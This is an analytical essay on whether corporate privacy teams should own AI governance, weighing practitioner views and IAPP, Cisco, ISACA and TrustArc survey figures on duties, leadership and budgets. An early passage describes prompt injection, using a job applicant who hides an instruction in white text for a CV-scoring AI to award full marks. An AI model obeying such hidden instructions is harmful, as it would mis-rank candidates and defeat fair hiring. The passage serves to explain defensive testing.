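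In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Teresa Troester-Falk, a privacy practitioner and founder of BlueSky PrivacyStack, gives a more detailed account of what privacy training doesn't cover. Troester-Falk sorts the work into what privacy staff should keep, learn, redirect to others or buy. They can keep their methods for reviewing suppliers and the purposes of data use. They need to learn, for example, what deletion means once a supplier has trained a model on someone's data. Erasing the original record may not remove its influence on the model, and removing that influence could require retraining or specialised techniques that many suppliers have not adopted at scale.

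Troester-Falk says privacy teams should redirect the most technical work to other teams. Data scientists should test for bias, and engineers should handle controls on AI agents. Security staff should test for attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, a job applicant whose CV will be scored by AI could add an instruction to award full marks in white text. A privacy team can require these tests but is unlikely to know how to run them. Troester-Falk warns that privacy teams often absorb this work because nobody else has claimed it, and that doing so can weaken them over time. Troester-Falk admits, however, that the right team may be overloaded or may not exist.

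The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that firms that check other organisations' AI systems have trouble finding people who know enough about machine learning, law, and AI governance and standards. The government plans to support a separate AI assurance profession, and lists privacy as only one of several fields from which people could enter it, along with cybersecurity, data science, software development and internal auditing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) records the launch of a consortium that will write a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics. The roadmap concerns outside firms, so it is only indirect evidence about who should govern AI within a company, but it does suggest that privacy professionals will need more than a short course to do the technical parts of the work.

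Supporters of existing teams have two answers. Joseph Wallace, who directs data and AI governance at Adobe, wrote for the IAPP that AI governance is "not uniquely challenging" and exposes weaknesses that companies already had, such as badly labelled data. Chan points out that, in job advertisements for AI governance leads, one person is expected to handle ethics, security, privacy, suppliers and model testing, and argues that a company that has not decided who is responsible for these things will not do so by hiring someone. Both objections are stronger against a lone specialist than against a properly staffed team. Wallace may also underrate the new technical work, since better data labels would not stop an applicant's hidden instructions.

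The line between privacy staff and specialists is also becoming less clear. Casovan said in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that in some organisations the privacy person's job has become almost entirely about AI, and somebody else has taken over privacy.

### Where the disagreements lie

Almost all these writers want several professions involved, and none wants to exclude privacy staff. They disagree most about who decides. Chan would let the manager who runs a business process approve, restrict or stop its use of AI, with privacy, security and risk staff as advisers. SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich want a central team that can enforce safeguards across the company. Tanriverdi calls for privacy leadership but doesn't say whether it includes a veto. A company could agree with Tanriverdi that privacy staff ask valuable questions and still let a business manager overrule them.

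People disagree about whether privacy staff have the right skills partly because they disagree about what the work involves. Those who think AI governance is mainly about purpose, accountability and harm consider privacy staff qualified, while those who think of it as model testing do not. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving the same AI system to privacy, security and specialist reviewers and counting the faults each group found, but the writers discussed here rely on experience and argument.

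Whether one function or several should govern AI depends heavily on the size of the organisation. Rámiš and Nonnemann are writing about the many employers that cannot pay for a full-time AI governance officer, and SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich about companies with large AI ambitions, so both pairs could be right. The choice is harder for companies in between, and SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich do not say how many AI systems, or what level of risk, would justify a separate team.

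## What the surveys show

The IAPP has surveyed its community about governance every year since 2015, and most of the figures in Jones's argument come from these surveys. The most important is the 2024 survey, in which more than 670 members in 45 countries and territories answered 78 questions, 25 of them about AI governance, over eight weeks in April and May. The IAPP published the results in its *Privacy Governance Report 2024*. It explains in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* that it reused the 2024 answers and added seven company case studies. It also gave the same figures for chief privacy officers when it announced its first digital governance report, in September 2024. Agreement among these three reports is therefore not additional evidence.

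The respondents were IAPP members who chose to take part, and 65% of their organisations had headquarters in North America. A company whose engineers govern AI without a privacy team probably has nobody in the sample. Casovan told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", but still thought it was clear that AI governance was drawing in privacy teams. The bias matters less for findings about whether privacy staff's own duties have grown, which they know first-hand, than for findings about who leads AI governance across the economy.

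### New duties for privacy teams

In 2024, 80% of respondents said their privacy function had taken on responsibility for at least one of twelve other fields. The IAPP's summary gives 81%, presumably because of rounding.

The IAPP reports the figures for individual fields in two ways. One chart covers only respondents with new duties, 68% of whom had gained AI governance. The executive summary gives the share of all respondents, which is 55%. The two figures are consistent because 81% of respondents had new duties, and 68% of 81% is about 55%. Multiplying by 81% also reproduces the IAPP's whole-sample figures for cybersecurity compliance (32%) and platform liability (19%), so it should work for fields where the IAPP gives only the higher figure.

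| Field | Share of respondents with new duties | Approximate share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 68% | 55% |
| Data governance | 60% | 49% |
| Cybersecurity compliance | 40% | 32% |
| Data ethics | 37% | 30% |
| Consumer protection | 24% | 19% |
| Platform liability | 23% | 19% |
| Content moderation and online safety | 9% | 7% |
| Competition | 5% | 4% |

The survey supports Jones's argument well on AI and data governance, but much less well on the other digital rules he listed at the start of his 2024 article. Only about one privacy function in 14 had taken on online safety, and one in 25 had taken on competition law. The online safety share is probably higher among social networks and marketplaces. Some duties under the EU's Digital Services Act may also be counted under platform liability, which the IAPP defines broadly enough to include ordinary websites. Even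 so, the figures show privacy teams adding AI and data work, with only a small minority becoming responsible for digital regulation as a whole.

In the survey, "cybersecurity" means complying with cybersecurity regulations. A privacy team with this duty might work out whether the company must report an attack to a regulator, while the security department still has to stop it. The average privacy team in the survey had six cybersecurity professionals, compared with three privacy analysts and two privacy lawyers. So some respondents evidently counted security colleagues as members of the privacy team, and those colleagues may have been doing the compliance work all along.

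Among chief privacy officers, 69% had taken on responsibility for AI governance, 69% for data governance and ethics, 37% for cybersecurity compliance and 20% for platform liability. The AI figure is 14 percentage points higher than for privacy functions in general, while the platform liability figure differs by only one point. Company size may explain part of the AI gap, since large companies use AI more and are probably more likely to have a chief privacy officer.

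These figures count responsibilities, which can be small. The 55% would include both a lawyer who reads two AI contracts a year and a department that approves every model. The IAPP also states in its headline that over 80% of privacy *professionals* have new duties, although it asked about the privacy *function*. In a team of fifteen, one person may have taken on all the AI work.

The surveys also don't show that the share of privacy teams with AI duties is growing. The 55% for 2024 is below both of the IAPP's 2023 figures, 57% and 63%. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* puts the 2024 share at 59% without explaining the difference. Changes in wording or in who answered could easily account for gaps of this size. The safest conclusion is that somewhat more than half of the privacy functions in the IAPP's community had AI duties by 2024, and that many already had them a year earlier.

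The share of respondents naming AI governance among their organisation's top five strategic priorities rose from 20% in 2022 to 33% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. Only 8% gave the same priority to setting up an AI governance team, a share that the IAPP says had fallen significantly. The IAPP infers that organisations were giving the work to existing teams. That is plausible and would fit Jones's prediction, but some companies may have dropped the priority because they had already set up a team.

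A much larger survey from outside the association had a similar result. Cisco (2026), the networking and security company, questioned more than 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals with privacy responsibilities in 12 markets, and 90% said AI had expanded their privacy programmes. They work closer to engineering than most IAPP members do, so their agreement is useful. But a programme can expand simply because more of the company's software now uses personal data. The 90% would include a team that does many more ordinary privacy reviews but has no say over whether a model is accurate or fair.

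### Who leads AI governance

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that privacy and legal tied as the functions most likely to have primary responsibility for AI governance, at 22% each. The figures for functions that had, or would have, additional responsibility were much higher, at 57% for privacy, 55% for legal, 53% for security and 52% for IT. These higher figures leave out organisations where the function already has primary responsibility, so adding a function's two percentages gives a rough total for its involvement.

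| Function | Leads AI governance | Has or will have an additional role | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% | 79% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% | 77% |
| IT | 17% | 52% | 69% |
| Security | 5% | 53% | 58% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% | 54% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% | 41% |

Even among the IAPP's own members, privacy teams led AI governance in fewer than one organisation in four. They were involved, or soon would be, in about four out of five, but so were legal teams. These figures fit Jones's image of a village very well, but give little support to the view that privacy teams now lead AI governance. The additional roles also include some that respondents only expected.

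AdExchanger wrote in 2026 that, according to IAPP research, 67% of companies gave primary responsibility for AI governance to the privacy function. The actual share was 22%. The 67% seems to come from a one-page IAPP summary of how many organisations were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act. Overall, 52% were confident, and this rose to 67% among organisations "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function".

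The confidence figures are the IAPP's closest thing to evidence that privacy *should* lead. Confidence was higher still, at 74%, where an ethics and compliance department led, and only 36% where IT did. The IAPP concludes that privacy and ethics departments are better candidates for the job than IT, but nobody checked whether the confident organisations complied. A privacy officer will also naturally know more about a programme run by the privacy team than one run by IT, and may trust it more. Organisations where IT led were less likely to be using AI, so they may have had less reason to prepare for the law. The groups are also fairly small. According to the report, 24 organisations had put security in charge, and if those are the 5% in the table, about 110 had put privacy in charge.

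The seven case studies better explain how privacy teams come to lead. At IBM, the chief privacy office extended its system for tracking privacy assessments to cover AI, hired technical specialists, and became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams had worked together on GDPR compliance for almost five years before the company combined them in a central AI governance programme in 2022. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair the council that reviews high-risk uses. At the recruitment company Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal risks of machine learning in 2018 and brought in IT. The programme moved further towards privacy and compliance after a chief technology officer left.

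In these three companies, privacy staff had a working procedure and saw the problem early, much as Jones would expect. The other cases are more mixed. At Boston Consulting Group, a chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee the AI risk process. Cohere, which develops AI models, relies on a machine learning team that includes safety engineers as well as legal and policy staff. A company that builds models has engineers who understand the models' faults, so it has less reason to start from its privacy procedures. These cases come from an IAPP report on seven companies that were willing to describe their governance, so they can illustrate these routes but cannot show how common each one is.

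People in other professions give different answers about who is responsible for AI. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Asked who would be ultimately responsible for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. ISACA's preview of the results does not mention any privacy role.

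The two surveys can both be right, because their questions differed. A privacy team may run the reviews while the board answers for any harm. But an association of privacy staff found privacy near the top, while one with roots in computer auditing found technology executives there. In surveys like these, the answer to who leads AI governance probably depends a good deal on whom the researchers ask.

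### How far companies have joined up their governance

The IAPP asked its members 74 questions for its 2025 survey, which ran from April to June. More than 600 people in 45 countries and territories responded. Jones and colleagues report that 35% of organisations had an analog model, with separate teams; 48% had an augmented model, in which the teams coordinate; and 17% had an aligned model, with a single structure. Jones had called the vast majority of companies analog in 2024, but he was drawing on interviews with senior leaders rather than a survey, so the lower share in 2025 isn't evidence of rapid progress.

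The IAPP also equates integration with maturity in its chart, which runs from a "less mature, siloed approach" to a "more mature, coordinated approach". The shares do not show whether aligned companies break fewer rules or build safer products, or which profession is in charge. A company could count as aligned whether its privacy team is at the centre or has been reduced to a small unit under the chief risk officer.

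Self-assessments of this kind can be misleading, as TrustArc's *2026 Global Privacy Benchmarks Report* (2026) shows. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, surveyed 1,844 executives, privacy staff and other employees. The share describing their organisation's privacy management as "strategic" or "transformative", the two highest grades, rose from 35% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, while TrustArc's index of privacy competence fell from 61% to 53%. The index is also self-reported, but it combines answers to many narrower questions. People may well rate their organisation more highly when they choose an overall label than when they answer questions about its training, board and daily decisions.

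In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 39% of respondents had a committee that dealt with AI, alone or among other subjects. Among organisations working on AI governance, the figure was 49%. Cisco found in 2026 that only 23% of organisations lacked a dedicated AI governance committee. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but such committees have probably become much more common. Only 12% of Cisco's respondents called theirs mature and proactive, so many of these committees may do little in practice.

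### Budgets and staff

The unchanged median privacy budget of $375,000 is an approximate figure. It is the midpoint of a band in the IAPP's report, $250,000 to $499,999, and most of the report's other medians are also midpoints. If the IAPP calculated its medians by taking the midpoints of bands, the typical budget could have risen from $260,000 to $480,000 without changing the median. The figure does show that the middle organisation stayed in the same band while its privacy team took on more work.

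The mean budget rose from $1.60 million in 2023 to $1.75 million in 2024, which the IAPP presents as a moderate recovery. It was still below the 2022 mean of $1.80 million, even before adjusting for inflation. Very large companies raise the mean. Those with more than 80,000 employees spent an average of about $7.1 million, while those with 100 to 999 spent about $620,000.

In 2024, 74% of respondents said their privacy budget was less than sufficient for their organisation's obligations, and 64% said the same of their AI governance budget. Among organisations where the privacy team led AI governance, 66% had less than $100,000 a year for it, which in many countries would not pay for one experienced specialist. Survey respondents rarely say their budgets are too large, but budgets this small would make it hard to buy the statistical and security testing that a privacy team cannot do itself.

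Staffing was also tight. Privacy teams grew by 5.7% in the year before the 2024 survey, about half the rate reported in 2022, and 57% stayed the same size. In one chart, 55% of respondents agreed that a shortage of the right privacy skills or resources limited what they could deliver. The IAPP's one-page summary gives the figure as 70%, which matches the chart only if the 15% who were undecided are included.

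Organisations' AI staffing plans most directly support Jones's argument about scarce resources. Only 10 of 671 respondents said their organisation would need no additional AI governance staff in the coming year, yet just 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional. Unless they changed their plans, most would have to use existing staff, as Jones predicted. This doesn't show that those staff had time to spare, and the budget answers suggest that many did not.

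The 2025 survey was more encouraging. Jones and colleagues found that 87% of organisations would continue to invest in digital governance even if governments removed regulations. Respondents' three main motives were reputation, consumer expectations and technological risk. If organisations did keep investing, the work would depend less on new laws than Jones's 2024 article implied. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents' jobs depended on the investment. Half of the digital governance professionals surveyed also thought senior leaders did not appreciate how the role could help the business grow, which suggests that funding may not be secure.

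By 2026 the mood was more pessimistic. For the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), an index of digital risks, nearly 600 people working in privacy, AI governance, cybersecurity law and related fields each chose the three most important risks from a list of 22. Politicians giving governance and compliance a lower priority came first, at 24%. A lack of budget and resources received 20%, and businesses giving governance a lower priority 18%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 14%, so these concerns are real but not overwhelming. The survey measured fears about the present and near future, not how many companies have made cuts. LaLonde and Jones, who used the same survey, warn that organisations without enough money cannot modernise their data governance or recruit the people they need.

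Outside surveys differ on whether privacy teams will get more money. In ISACA's annual State of Privacy survey (ISACA, 2026), the median privacy staff fell from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026, and half of respondents expected a smaller budget within twelve months (Business Wire, 2026). Just over half saw skills gaps among privacy professionals, most often in technical expertise, which is also what AI governance most requires of them. Nearly half said their teams were training people from outside privacy for privacy roles, so some companies are short of staff for privacy work itself.

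Cisco, by contrast, reports that 43% of organisations had increased privacy spending in the past year and that 93% planned to put more resources into privacy and data governance over the next two years. TrustArc found that 62% of respondents expected demand for privacy roles at their company to rise, up from 48% a year earlier. More than half of TrustArc's respondents came from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, which can better afford to hire. Respondents may also report high demand when no new posts have been approved, for example because their team has just lost three of its eight people.
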